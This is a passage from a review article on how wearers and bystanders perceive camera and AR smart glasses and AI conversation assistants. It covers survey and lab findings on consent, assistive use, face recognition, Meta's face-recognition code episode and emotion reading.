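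The samples differ too. O'Hagan and colleagues recruited mainly through online groups for fans of augmented and virtual reality, and 78% of their respondents lived in Britain or the United States. Their survey didn't vary the place, although Wang and colleagues cite it as finding a strong effect of setting. The best evidence on place therefore comes from Wang and colleagues' six scenes, where place and relationship change together.

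### Is silence in a meeting consent?

Wang and colleagues asked bystanders what they would do if they discovered someone recording them, and allowed several answers. Depending on the scene, 52% to 80% would try to avoid the camera, 31% to 51% would show discomfort with a gesture, 26% to 51% would ask the wearer to stop, and 31% to 39% would ask the wearer to delete the recording. Few would complain to the authorities; the highest share was 13%, in the gym.

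In five of the six scenes, only 10% to 15% would do nothing. In the work meeting, 35% would.

The fact that the colleagues knew the wearer can't explain this, because the party guests and travel companions also knew the wearer and few of them would have tolerated the recording. Something about work makes the difference, and the paper offers two explanations. One is that people expect someone to document a meeting, which would make the recording fairly normal. In Nissenbaum's theory, information flowing from a meeting into someone's minutes fits the setting. The other is that workplace dynamics discourage people from resisting.

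The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. In the meeting, bystanders were not significantly more concerned than wearers, which fits the idea that everyone saw the recording as normal. But people were more willing to directly ask for recording to stop or be deleted in unfamiliar settings than in familiar ones. Asking a colleague to stop may have consequences for months, unlike asking a stranger, so some of the 35% may have been avoiding conflict.

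Neither explanation amounts to consent. The question was about discovering a recording, so nobody in the scene had asked permission beforehand, and people who do nothing at that point are only tolerating it. Consent also requires that people can refuse without being penalized. The European data protection authorities' 2020 guidelines treat a worker's consent to an employer as unlikely to be freely given, because the worker may fear the consequences of refusing. A colleague has less power than an employer, and the scene doesn't mention anyone's rank.

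Researchers could test for deference by changing who wears the glasses. If more people stay silent when a manager records than when a junior employee does, despite stating the same level of concern, then rank is keeping them quiet. This matters for social assistants because their intended wearer is often the junior person in the conversation. If deference explains the 35%, a junior employee wearing the glasses should expect less deference from a boss, who can say "take those off". But a manager who wore an assistant to a staff appraisal would probably meet no objections, and could not tell from that how the employee felt.

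The most popular response to a camera is to avoid it, which a conversation partner can hardly do. A shopper can walk around a person who is filming, but someone talking to a wearer would have to look away, cover her face or leave, all of which are rude. The main option left is to speak up, and people do that less often with those they know than with strangers.

Social pressure might keep wearers considerate, but it doesn't work if the people around them say nothing. Asked what would lead people to protect others' privacy, 57.3% of wearers and 66.2% of bystanders chose social pressure, meaning the wish to avoid dissatisfaction or conflict. More wearers chose being in a sensitive place (62.5%) and moral responsibility (61.6%), and far fewer chose legal requirements (38.8%). However, a wearer may not consider a friend's living room a sensitive place.

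### People who have actually worn the glasses

All of these answers are intentions, and only 23.3% of Wang and colleagues' "wearers", about 54 people, had ever used smart glasses. The researchers recruited the wearers from enthusiast groups, brand communities and forums, so those who hadn't were mostly people interested in the product. The bystanders came from university mailing lists. More than 80% of the participants had a bachelor's degree, and 93% of the bystanders were 35 or younger. The sample is therefore better evidence of how two groups of young, educated people in China differ than of how worried people in China are overall.

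Wang and colleagues checked whether unfamiliarity explained the gap between wearers and bystanders. Wearers who were more familiar with smart glasses were less concerned about other people's privacy. Bystanders' concern stayed high at every level of familiarity, although the paper's discussion describes a gradual decline. The gap was wider among people who knew the technology well, but the result for the most familiar bystanders is based on few people, since only 4.4% of bystanders, about 13, had used such glasses.

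The pattern has at least two explanations. Wearers may become less worried because they record for months and nobody complains, though people who notice the camera often say nothing. Or the people who buy the glasses and keep wearing them may be those who never worried much. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by surveying everyone once; they would have to follow new wearers over time.

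*In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues, 2024) was a 14-day diary study of 15 people who wore Ray-Ban Stories, the camera glasses that preceded the Ray-Ban Meta, in everyday life and were interviewed at the end. The participants came from a Reddit forum for the product. Six already used the glasses and nine were new to them. The new users thought more critically about the glasses than the existing users did. This matches the decline that Wang and colleagues found, here in people who were actually wearing the device. Both explanations remain possible, though, because the existing users had chosen the glasses long before the study began.

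The diaries also suggest that wearers aren't careless about other people's privacy. Participants thought the glasses' ordinary appearance hid the technology from people who didn't know about it, and they considered the existing privacy indicators ineffective. This left wearers to protect the people around them, which they found emotionally burdensome. They also felt a stigma attached to wearing the glasses. They wanted a signal conspicuous enough to tell others about a recording but discreet enough not to draw attention to themselves.

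Wearers want to avoid suspicion, and the people around them want to know when a camera is present. Both wishes are reasonable, but no single signal can fully satisfy them, because making the camera obvious protects other people and also attracts suspicion. Attracting attention would be especially hard on someone who uses a social assistant because conversations make them anxious.

The diary study's fifteen participants were volunteers from a fan forum, so their accounts can show what kinds of feelings arise but not how common they are. Their glasses, Ray-Ban Stories, took photos and videos but didn't comment on anyone's expression, so no participant had to explain to a friend that the glasses had labelled her confused.

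Kaviani, Lyall and Koppel surveyed 608 owners of smart glasses and 429 non-owners in 2022 for *Exploring social perceptions of everyday smartglass use in Australia* (2024). Non-owners were more concerned about privacy, antisocial behaviour and potential harm, while owners felt the glasses suited the image they wanted to project. Age could account for part of this difference, because 41% of the non-owners were over 50, compared with 1% of the owners.

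In the same survey, 102 of the 607 owners who answered (17%) said they had used the glasses in a prohibited way, such as recording without consent or in a place that forbids it, and another 63 (10%) said "maybe". Among owners under 25, 36% said yes and 34% said "maybe". People tend to underreport bad behaviour, so the true figures could be higher. But Kaviani and colleagues recruited partly through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and offered prizes, so their owners may not be typical. Still, the figures suggest that some wearers do what people on camera object to most. Wang and colleagues' wearers scored nearly 6 out of 7 for the intention to protect others, but they were mostly describing glasses they didn't have.

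### The same question from both sides

Enthusiasts and university students may differ for reasons unrelated to who wears the glasses. O'Hagan and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same people answer as the user of a headset, as a bystander who had consented, and as a bystander who had not. In each role, respondents chose how much the headset should reveal about what it was doing: nothing, only that it was active, the type of activity, or a live view of everything.

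As users, respondents would reveal about as much as they wanted to know as bystanders who had consented. O'Hagan and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't put their own privacy above that of others. But the same respondents wanted to know considerably more as bystanders who hadn't consented, and for the most intrusive activities nearly half of them wanted the live view. So what users would reveal matches what bystanders want to know only when someone has already asked for permission, which doesn't happen in most everyday encounters with smart glasses.

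For *Consent in the Age of AR* (2022), Rixen, Colley and colleagues asked 148 American participants to imagine either seeing information about a stranger or being the stranger whose information someone else sees. Half of each group imagined the information in AR glasses, beside a person a few yards away, and the other half imagined it in a social media feed on a phone. Everyone rated their comfort with 17 types of information, once for information the stranger had shared and once for information obtained another way, such as by software inferring it.

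The people on display were about one point less comfortable than the viewers on a seven-point scale. This gap is roughly twice the gap in concern that Wang and colleagues found, although comfort with a display and concern about a recording are different measures. Because both roles came from the same pool of participants and answered the same question, this result is better evidence that the role matters. The table shows some of the average ratings for AR glasses, from −3 (very uncomfortable) to 3 (very comfortable).

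| Information | Shared by the person: viewer | Shared by the person: person on display | Obtained another way: viewer | Obtained another way: person on display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Interests | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Occupation | 1.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Employer | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| Mental health | −0.1 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −2.0 |

Viewers and strangers disagreed most about information that the stranger had shared. Viewers were fairly comfortable seeing a stranger's employer if the stranger had made it public, but the strangers were uncomfortable with this, a gap of two points. When the information came from elsewhere, both groups were uncomfortable and the gap shrank to 0.6 points. Rixen and colleagues suggest that viewers feel less guilty when they know the stranger shared the information. This reassures the stranger less, as she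 may have posted her job on a profile page without expecting it to appear beside her in the street.

SocialMind's note about the partner's dogs falls between these two cases, since she mentioned them herself but didn't choose to have that saved. By analogy with the table, the wearer would probably feel that she had volunteered the fact, and she would probably be less comfortable with that reasoning. The analogy is loose, because Rixen and colleagues' participants imagined strangers who never spoke to each other.

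Participants also rated how much they would want to be informed, and asked for permission, each time somebody viewed information about them. For AR glasses, the average ratings were 6.4 out of 7 for being informed and 6.5 for being asked permission, compared with 5.0 and 5.5 for phones. Those who had read about the glasses were neutral about using such a feature (4.1), so people who strongly wanted to be asked might well use it themselves. Rixen and colleagues doubt that people would still want to be asked if they received dozens of requests in a short time on a busy street. A conversation partner would have to answer only one request, from a person she was already talking to.

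## Which uses of the camera do people accept?

Most of the surveys so far asked about glasses that film. A social assistant also analyzes the image, and people may mind that more than the filming. A conversation partner might accept a camera that detects faces without storing them, but object to software that identifies her by name or labels her expression as annoyed. Her reaction may also depend on why the wearer wants the help.

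### Helping a blind or autistic wearer

*Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* complemented its online comparison of a visible and a hidden camera with an in-person study. The researchers built GlAccess, software for smart glasses that speaks into a blind wearer's ear when somebody approaches. It reports how far away the person is, on which side, and whether they are looking at the wearer. It gives a name if it has learned the face, and otherwise guesses age and gender. Ten blind people wore the glasses while walking along a university corridor, and forty sighted participants took turns walking towards them. The blind participants asked the people they met for the number of the nearest office. The sighted participants knew that a camera would record the corridor, but not that the person they met would be wearing one.

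Afterwards they rated statements about the device from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The 180 people in the online experiment had rated the same statements after watching a video of such an encounter.

| Statement | Online, after a video | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people may use it in public | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Anyone may use it in public | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| It may use an image once, to detect someone | 1.8 | 2.6 |
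| It may record images to improve the system | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Single use makes me uncomfortable | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| Recording makes me uncomfortable | −0.1 | 1.0 |

People were more willing to let blind people use the device than to let anyone use it, by 1.2 points online and 1.8 in person. The same respondents rated the same device for both groups of wearers, so the gap reflects who the wearer is. *The AT Effect* (2016), an earlier survey of 1,200 people by Halley Profita and colleagues, similarly found that observers judged public use of a head-worn display more acceptable if they learned that it supported a person with a disability.

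One likely reason is that people understand what the wearer is using the camera for. A participant in the corridor study worried that people in general "may use it to analyze our personal information for some bad purpose". People would hardly suspect that of a blind person looking for an office. Fairness probably matters too, since the glasses give a blind person information about who is in the corridor that sighted people already get by looking.

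Some of the limits people set can be explained by fairness, meaning that a blind person should get the same information a sighted person would. People were most comfortable with the device detecting their presence and distance, which any sighted stranger can see. More than half of the online group objected to it telling a blind stranger their name, which a sighted stranger couldn't learn by looking at them either. But fairness doesn't explain why the features they most often wanted to withhold were ethnicity, facial expression and age, which sighted people can see. For example, 48% of the online group and 36% of the in-person group wanted the device to leave out facial expression. These people seem to object to software labeling something they show to everybody. A spoken label such as "female, 20s" can be wrong, and it is more definite than a passerby's impression, which is vague and soon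 fades.

The blind participants cared most about distance, position and whether the other person was looking at them, and least about age. Blind and sighted people agreed on much, but they disagreed about head pose, which about 30% of sighted people wanted to withhold, and about facial expression. One blind woman said she would rather not ask someone for help if they were upset, and she would need to know their expression to tell.

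Two surveys found a sharper conflict between wearers and bystanders. Akter, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Privacy Concerns of the Visually Impaired and Sighted Bystanders*, questioned 128 people with visual impairments as wearers and 136 sighted people as bystanders. According to *From White Canes to Edge AI*, a review of navigation aids by Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), the wearers most wanted to know about expressions, gestures and activities, which the bystanders least wanted to share. A social assistant depends on those same cues. Wearers have far more reason to want them when talking with someone than when walking down a corridor, so the conflict is probably worse during conversations.

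The evidence on autistic wearers is more about benefit than acceptance. In 2019, Catalin Voss and colleagues published a randomised trial of 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12. Some of the children used Google Glass software at home that told them which emotion a relative's face was showing. On a standard scale of social behaviour, they gained about 4.6 points more than children who had only their usual treatment. The software read the faces of family members who had joined the trial for the child's sake, and the trial was not designed to find out how they felt about it. People outside the family, such as classmates or shop assistants, might feel differently.

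The corridor study's sighted participants were 19 to 39 years old, and most were students. The researchers deliberately recruited people likely to be early adopters of technology, so the public may be less accepting.

### Stating the purpose also reveals the disability

All the blind people in the study's videos had a white cane or a guide dog, so viewers could see what the glasses were for. Many people who would benefit from an assistant, such as those with low vision, autism or social anxiety, have no such sign and get the extra goodwill only by disclosing private medical information. In Rixen and colleagues' survey, people were less comfortable with a stranger seeing facts about their mental health than seeing their name, job or employer.

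*NavSight in the Wild* (2026) followed people with low vision who used an augmented-reality phone app to find their way outdoors. Ten participants felt at least somewhat comfortable using it in public, and eight said that it helped socially because it didn't reveal their condition. But four felt less comfortable in crowded places because, as one of them said of holding up the phone, "it may look like you are filming people". To dispel that suspicion, they would have had to tell strangers about their eyesight.

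The corridor study found the same conflict between blind and sighted participants. One blind participant would not wear bulkier glasses because they would draw unwanted attention, but a sighted participant thought it was important that others could tell the blind person was wearing a camera.

A wearer could describe the function without giving a diagnosis, for example by saying "These tell me who is nearby." That answers the practical question but leaves out the disability, which is the main reason people make an exception. Ratings for use by "anyone" were 1.2 to 1.8 points lower than for blind wearers, though still slightly positive, which suggests how much goodwill the wearer could lose. Saying "it's an assistive device" keeps more of that goodwill, but it reveals that there is a disability and may lead people to ask which one. The phrase would also stop helping if people without a disability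 started using it.

### Recalling a name and finding one out

More than 85% of the online group would let a blind person's glasses recognise them if they knew that person, and more than 30% would accept it if they didn't. The in-person participants were more negative than those who had watched a video. Both questions were about a blind wearer, so the assistive purpose did not make people as willing to be recognised by a stranger's glasses.

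The difference makes sense under Nissenbaum's theory that information should move by the norms of the setting it came from. Someone who introduces herself at a party expects the other guest to know her name next time, and a memory aid only reminds him of it if he forgets. Software that identifies strangers, however, gives him names they never shared with him.

Technically, though, both uses start the same way. To find out whether a face belongs to an acquaintance, the software has to analyse it and compare it with the stored ones. A memory aid that names only friends therefore still processes every face in view. Strangers' privacy then depends on what the developer does with the faces that don't match.

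Perera, Regenbrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t look at me like that*, let people experience live face recognition in a laboratory conversation. Fifty participants, nearly all students at the University of Otago in New Zealand, wore Snap Spectacles, AR glasses that displayed facts about the person opposite. The recognition was simulated. The glasses only detected that a face was present, and the researchers had loaded the facts beforehand from a questionnaire. Participants talked in pairs for three or four minutes to decide which of them should go to a pub quiz, and then changed partners. Each went through three versions:

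- Both saw the same amount about each other, and the glasses told them so.
- Each saw as much as they had asked to see, whatever the partner was willing to share, and the glasses showed which kinds of facts the partner could see.
- Each again saw as much as they had asked for, but without being told what the partner could see.

The facts ranged from a name alone to occupation, hobbies, skills and hometown. Questionnaires on trust, control and social acceptability showed no significant differences between the versions, and the trust and control scales worked poorly in this setting. The findings therefore come from the interviews, and Perera and colleagues chose not to count how many people held each view.

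Interviewees described it as a power imbalance when one person could see more about the other. Some thought they would distrust such a partner for relying on the display instead of getting to know them. Being told about the imbalance helped a little, but most wanted to choose what appeared. One wanted it "decided by me, not by the person who is looking at me". Some pointed out that anyone can look a person up online, but others replied that searching is a deliberate act, while the glasses show the information by default. Suggestions included revealing more as two people get to know each other and recognising only people who are wearing the glasses themselves.

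Interviewees also saw benefits. One self-described introvert felt more confident asking questions, and others welcomed a hint about common ground. Interviewees found the display more acceptable at conferences and in emergencies than in everyday life.

These conditions were mild. Everyone wore the glasses, had supplied the facts, and knew it was an experiment, which Perera and colleagues think may explain why some participants didn't notice the power imbalance or quickly got used to it. Someone facing the wearer of a social assistant has no display and hasn't filled in a form, so the imbalance would be greater than it was for these participants.

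### The NameTag case

In 2026, Meta came close to testing the distinction between recalling and identifying. The company had announced in 2021 that it would delete more than a billion Facebook users' faceprints, the sets of numbers computed from faces that software uses to match them. In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to add face recognition to its glasses under the internal name Name Tag. Engineers had considered both a version that recognised only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms and a broader one, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). In April, more than 70 advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), demanded that Meta drop the plan, warning that stalkers and abusers could silently identify strangers in public.

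On 4 June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that the glasses' companion app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times, contained face-recognition code. Core parts had been there since January. Meta hadn't switched the feature on, but three AI models for finding, cropping and encoding faces were on users' phones. Two outside researchers reproduced key parts of the analysis. If Meta had activated the feature, the app would have turned each face into a faceprint, checked it against a database on the phone and alerted the wearer to a match. It would have cropped the faces it didn't recognise and saved them in a folder marked "pending".

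Meta said that day that it was only exploring the technology, Android Authority reported. On 5 June, Meta released an update without the code. The following Monday, its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, called the feature purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). He also said that the company had made no "final decision on what to do here, if anything", according to Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). Meta denied that the removal was related to the report, according to Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026).

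It is hard to say whether this tool was only a memory aid. A May version of the app called it "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met". But the database could receive updates from Meta, and WIRED could not establish whose faces it would hold. A later report, WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*, found that Meta also had a licence for another company's software covering up to 10 million faces. That is far more people than any user could have met, but the figure may simply be the size of licence that the supplier sells.

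Whatever Meta intended, the "pending" folder is an example of how a memory aid can affect strangers. The wearer's phone would have held cropped pictures of the faces of people who passed the wearer in the street and never spoke to them. No user ever had the feature, so the case offers no evidence of how people react to it in daily life.

### Reading a mood from a face

SocialMind's six labels for a partner's face include both movements that a camera can see, such as "frowning", and states of mind that the software has to infer from movements, such as "confusion". A professor may frown because she is confused, because she is concentrating or because the sun is in her eyes. If the software wrongly labels her as confused, it may advise the student to explain something the professor already understands.

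In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the research, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time, and that they also scowl when they aren't angry. Software can therefore be very good at detecting scowls but poor at detecting anger. A social assistant can also use context and the person's words, which help, but Zandi and colleagues point out that software can misread expressions and intentions.

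Small error rates also add up. Software that was right about 95% of SocialMind's frames would still mislabel up to 90 in a ten-minute talk. GlAccess made more mistakes than that on simpler judgments. It scored about 0.78 for names, gender and head pose, on a measure where 1 is perfect, and one wearer was embarrassed to have called a woman "sir". Lee, Sato and colleagues (2021) reported in *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* that some wearers tried to cope by combining several of the device's estimates, but they had no sure way to check some of those estimates. A sighted wearer can look at the partner and overrule the label, though people who want help because they find faces hard to read are the least able to do that.

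In 2022, Microsoft withdrew emotion reading from its general face-analysis service, partly because scientists don't agree on what an emotion is. It kept the function for some accessibility uses, such as its Seeing AI app for blind people. The same scientific problem applied to those uses, but Microsoft evidently judged that the purpose justified the risk.

The evidence on how people feel about having their expressions or emotions read comes from questions about imagined uses. In the corridor study, 36% to 48% wanted the device to leave out facial expression, but none had had their expressions read, because GlAccess lacked that function. O'Hagan and colleagues' respondents were stricter, and most would not let a stranger's headset estimate their emotions without their agreement. The samples differ, and so do the questions. Participants in the corridor study were asked about a blind wearer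 and facial expressions, which are visible, while O'Hagan and colleagues asked about emotions, which people can keep to themselves. It would be reasonable to mind having one's emotions estimated much more.

People can object when the software misreads them, and also when it correctly reveals something they had chosen not to say. More accurate software would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. For example, it would more often detect irritation that an employee was hiding in a meeting, which current software can miss.

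Glasses can also make feelings harder to read. Participants in Perera and colleagues' study had this difficulty because the Spectacles hid their partners' eyes.

### Keeping a record of the day

Ma and colleagues studied online comments about the Looki L1, a camera whose main purpose is memory. The comments, 2,711 in English and 2,342 in Chinese, came from TikTok, Xiaohongshu, Instagram and YouTube between August and December 2025. The researchers used software to group them by topic, then read a sample from each group. They describe themes but don't give the share of comments in each, so the study can't show how common any view was. Most commenters were probably reacting to posts about the camera, not to meeting someone who wore it.

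Many commenters compared the device to *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology gone wrong, or to George Orwell's *1984*. A substantial group thought it could help people with dementia, memory loss or attention disorders. Assistive purposes thus win support for a device that records the day, as they do for glasses that detect passersby. But some commenters imagined it being used in nursing homes and kindergartens, where the people on camera would find it hardest to refuse.

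Commenters in the two languages differed in whom they expected to hold power over the record. Some English-language commenters imagined owning it themselves, and liked the idea of having proof when a partner or colleague denies having said something ("Bad news for gaslighters"). Some Chinese-language commenters expected employers to use such devices to control workers, or governments to use them to track citizens. The person being recorded is in much the same position in all these cases, because someone else owns an account of what she said and can search it later.

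Some also worried about hackers and the companies that store the data, and there are already some grounds for this. Engadget reported that Meta faced a class action after a Swedish newspaper found that workers in Kenya were reviewing footage from its glasses, including intimate scenes that the owners did not seem to know they had filmed.

A record of the day can also identify the people in it. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a patent for a system that would recognise people at an event such as a dinner party and give the wearer a highlight reel of clips from the night. Companies patent many things they never sell, but the patent suggests that a memory aid could easily combine uses that people judge very differently when asked about each one.

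### When the assistant saves no pictures

In the corridor study, recording mattered even more than who the wearer was. The in-person participants rated recording 2.9 points more uncomfortable than an image that the device used once, while the gap between blind wearers and anyone else was 1.8 points. Deleting every image immediately therefore removes a large objection.

Deleting the images does not address objections to what the software infers from them. After giving their first answers, the corridor participants, who already knew about the camera, watched a video showing what the software could infer about a person, such as age, gender, ethnicity and hair colour. Both the in-person and online groups then became less willing to let just anyone use the device. The in-person group also became less comfortable with blind people using it. Online, the number uncomfortable with this rose from 38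 to 50 of 180, which could be due to chance.

Perera and colleagues' interviewees also complained of a power imbalance when the glasses only displayed a few lines of text. They were bothered by what their partner knew, and deleting a photograph would not have changed that.

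## How do people behave when the glasses are in the room?

Nearly all the figures so far describe what people expect to feel or do. Studies of actual encounters are rarer and much smaller. SocialMind's trial included 20 real conversations, but only the wearers answered its questionnaire. Other researchers have watched or questioned the people facing the wearer, but never with a finished social assistant in ordinary use.

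Several of them used Spectacles, a name that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, has given to two different products. The Spectacles of 2016 and 2018 were sunglasses that filmed short videos. The later AR Spectacles, which went to developers, also have a display.

### Fifteen minutes opposite a pair of Spectacles

A social assistant is usually used in conversations where only one person has the glasses. Chung, Fu and colleagues (2023) set up five such conversations in a laboratory for *Negotiating Dyadic Interactions through the Lens of Augmented Reality Glasses*. Four pairs were strangers and one pair were acquaintances, and nine of the ten people were in their early twenties. One person in each pair left the room, put on AR Spectacles and chose a cartoon filter, such as a deer or a clown, to overlay on the partner's face. The two then spent 15 minutes agreeing on ten items they would need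 to survive in a desert. The partner could see the glasses but not the filter. Afterwards, the pairs sketched better glasses on a whiteboard, partners could try the Spectacles, and researchers interviewed each person separately for 45 minutes.

Four of the five partners said they had felt slightly uneasy during the exercise, and the fifth was indifferent. The four were bothered by not knowing what the wearer saw. Nobody had yet told them that the glasses could record, so recording can't explain the unease. One said he felt that the wearer was "more superior than me" for seeing something he couldn't. Another worried that the wearer might be changing her appearance, even though she trusted the researchers.

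Partners also missed seeing the wearer's eyes, which the dark lenses hid. One couldn't tell whether the wearer had understood his ideas, and another had to judge the wearer's mood from her voice alone. Ordinary sunglasses would cause some of the same trouble. The study had no pairs who talked without the glasses, so it can't separate the effect of the lenses from that of the display. With clear lenses, partners might complain less about eye contact but just as much about not knowing what the wearer sees.

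The wearers had a better time. Four of the five felt more relaxed because of the filters, and one who is usually nervous with strangers found it easier to talk. Chung and colleagues describe this as a gain in power, though the wearers mostly talked about feeling at ease. They showed some awareness of their advantage. One tried not to laugh at what she saw, and another remarked that only people with the glasses can choose whether to record. But at the whiteboard, the pairs designed almost entirely for wearers and proposed only two features for the other person, a light that shows what kind of effect is on and a projection of the wearer's view.

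Midway through the interviews, the researchers asked participants whether they knew the Spectacles could record video. Nine of the ten were surprised, including all five who had been wearing them. "That changes everything," one partner said. But the glasses must already have been capturing the partner's face, because a filter has to follow the face it covers. Participants had evidently not thought about capture, or hadn't minded it, and reacted strongly only to the idea of a saved video. The researchers had also been filming the sessions with their own equipment, presumably with everyone's knowledge, so the objection was to recording that participants would not have noticed.

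In the videos, one wearer kept turning her head to make the filter fit, and her partner asked what she was seeing. Once he knew, he sat up, leaned in and turned his face towards her more often so that the filter would work. Another wearer leaned into the whiteboard and walked around his partner to line up the image, yet both men later said the conversation had not been unusual. Two other partners noticed the wearer reacting to something and said nothing about it. People who seem undisturbed may therefore have noticed something odd and chosen not to mention it.

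### Knowing things about the person opposite

Unlike a cartoon filter, a social assistant gives the wearer information about the conversation partner. In *To See and Be Seen* (Regenbrecht, Knott and colleagues, 2024), 54 people spent about 15 minutes in the atrium of a business school at the University of Otago, next to a busy café. Roughly half wore AR Spectacles, and the other half, called bystanders, watched them. All had agreed to take part, and signs told passers-by that an experiment was in progress. Each participant wore a card describing an invented person. Anyone could read the name, age and hobbies on the card, but the glasses added details such as how often the person blinked. These details were random numbers, and the software collected no data on anyone's behaviour.

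Reading the cards still embarrassed people, even though the facts were fictional and nobody was losing any privacy. A wearer had to stare at the card for a while from a certain distance as the other person held still, and the researchers' field notes describe discomfort on both sides. The awkwardness came from looking somebody up in front of them. One bystander also objected that wearers "were looking at our badges, and not at the faces". Clearer lenses would not have helped with this, because the wearers' attention was on the text.

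Wearers at Otago noticed their advantage more readily than those in the filter study, perhaps because they were seeing facts about people. One said, "I can see whatever I want about them", and described the dynamic as uneven. Another felt he ought to tell bystanders what he was reading, but wearers rarely shared what they saw unless somebody asked. Many people ended up in separate groups of wearers and bystanders. Others formed mixed pairs, in which the wearer described the text that only the wearer could see.

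People gave milder answers in the questionnaires than in the conversations. The 26 bystanders who answered thought the wearers looked awkward, but they judged the glasses appropriate to the setting and not rude, and on average felt neither comfortable nor uncomfortable watching. The 28 wearers tended to agree that they were aware of continuous data capture of their behaviour, although no such capture was taking place. The statement they rated referred to "the fact that" their data was being captured, so some may have believed the questionnaire. Yet they reported little concern about their privacy. Either they trusted the university or they had given up worrying about privacy, and Regenbrecht and colleagues found signs of both in the group discussions.

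### Strangers who hadn't volunteered

Everyone in those two studies had signed up for research on AR glasses. A decade earlier, *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) studied café customers who hadn't. The researchers held 12 sessions of 20 to 90 minutes in eight Seattle cafés in 2013, when Google Glass was new. One researcher sat and worked while wearing video glasses with a dummy camera attached. A second then interviewed 31 customers about the glasses.

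Eleven of the 31 customers interviewed had not particularly noticed the glasses. The share among all customers was probably higher, because the researchers deliberately approached people who had reacted to the device or were likely to have seen it, and left alone those absorbed in a laptop or a deep conversation. When the interviewer explained that such glasses could record, 16 people were indifferent, 12 reacted negatively and one reacted positively, with some expressing more than one feeling. Seventeen said they would want the wearer to ask before recording them.

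Indifferent customers often pointed out that phones and security cameras already film them. One retired marine biologist said he would look at the wearer and wouldn't mind if the man didn't look like "a pervert". It is harder to judge software this way, since even a friendly wearer may not know what the company does with the data.

Chung and colleagues' laboratory participants reacted more negatively to recording than the café customers did, who were discussing a stranger at another table. The laboratory participants had spent most of an hour with a device before they learned what it could do, and they may have felt that somebody should have told them.

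The customers who thought glasses differed from phones mainly said that filming with glasses is subtle (16 people), that the devices were too rare for anyone to expect them (eight), and that recording is so easy (five). Subtlety has become a bigger problem since 2013. The researchers' mock-up was a visible gadget, while current camera glasses look like ordinary eyewear, as wearers in the diary study by Bhardwaj and colleagues pointed out. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos, reports that when AR glasses resemble regular ones, others can't tell whether the wearer is using them or is free to talk. Recording still takes only the press of a button on the frame.

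The glasses are becoming less rare, however, and makers now sell millions of pairs a year. One customer predicted that if they became popular, "people would be clued in", but it is not clear that this has happened. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* reports that Brian X. Chen of The New York Times took 200 photos and videos with Ray-Ban Meta glasses on trains, on hiking trails and in parks, and nobody confronted him. This is one journalist's experience, and he suggests that people may stay silent because it is rude to comment on a stranger's glasses. Most bystanders in the survey by Wang and colleagues said they would try to avoid the camera once they had discovered the recording, but in public most people may never discover it.

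The glasses have also gained abilities that the café interviews barely covered. When the interviewer asked about video, customers worried about who might see it or recognise them in it, but nobody asked them about software that would interpret their expressions while they talked.

### Friends and family of people who own camera glasses

The best evidence about people the wearer already knows comes from a study of Snap's older Spectacles, which are sunglasses with a camera. In *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild*, Bipat, Bos and colleagues (2019) surveyed 191 owners about two weeks after they set up the glasses and interviewed 39 people who had owned a pair for three to twenty months. All four researchers were affiliated with Snap, which helped recruit the participants and had an interest in favourable results. They didn't speak to anyone the owners had filmed, so all the reactions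 are second-hand.

One owner often heard "Are you filming me now?" from people he talked to. Another said that in most of his clips somebody is asking what the light on the glasses means. Others described positive reactions. On one skiing trip the family was keen to get into the shots, and friends at a barbecue were "shocked" when the host sent them videos afterwards, but loved them.

An owner who played with their niece explained the appeal most clearly, saying that children "freeze up when they see a camera", so the glasses capture "a natural moment". The comment supports the idea that people become guarded when they know about a camera, but it also suggests that they act naturally around camera glasses only because they don't notice them. A conversation partner who seems calm may therefore not have accepted the camera.

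These owners mostly filmed outdoors, during sports, on holidays and at special events, in clips of 10 to 30 seconds. About a quarter of those surveyed said they used the glasses all the time, but many interviewees considered everyday life too mundane to film. Their friends could usually guess from the occasion, such as a birthday party, when the camera might be on, but the occasion would not help them guess with an assistant that follows every conversation.

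### When the assistant is switched on

Unlike the studies described so far, one recent experiment included an assistant that advised the wearer on what to say. *ChatAR*, the conversation aid that does not use facial expressions, listens to the wearer's speech and displays facts related to the topic. Its camera locates the partner's face so that the text can float over it and the wearer keeps looking roughly toward the partner.

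In the first of two tests, sixteen Japanese students took turns watching another student silently read a paragraph through a HoloLens 2, a large AR headset that leaves the eyes visible. The watchers then guessed how much of the time the other student had been reading. Their average guess was 51% when the text was fixed in space beside the watcher's head and 29% when it was over the watcher's face. The true figure was close to 100%, because reading was the wearer's only task.

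The same students then each had two two-minute conversations with an experimenter who wore the headset both times. The assistant was on in one and off in the other, and nobody told the students which was which. They rated each conversation from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Assistant on | Assistant off |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer's eye movements were appropriate | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Conversation was smooth | 5.8 | 5.9 |
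| Conversation was lively | 5.8 | 5.1 |
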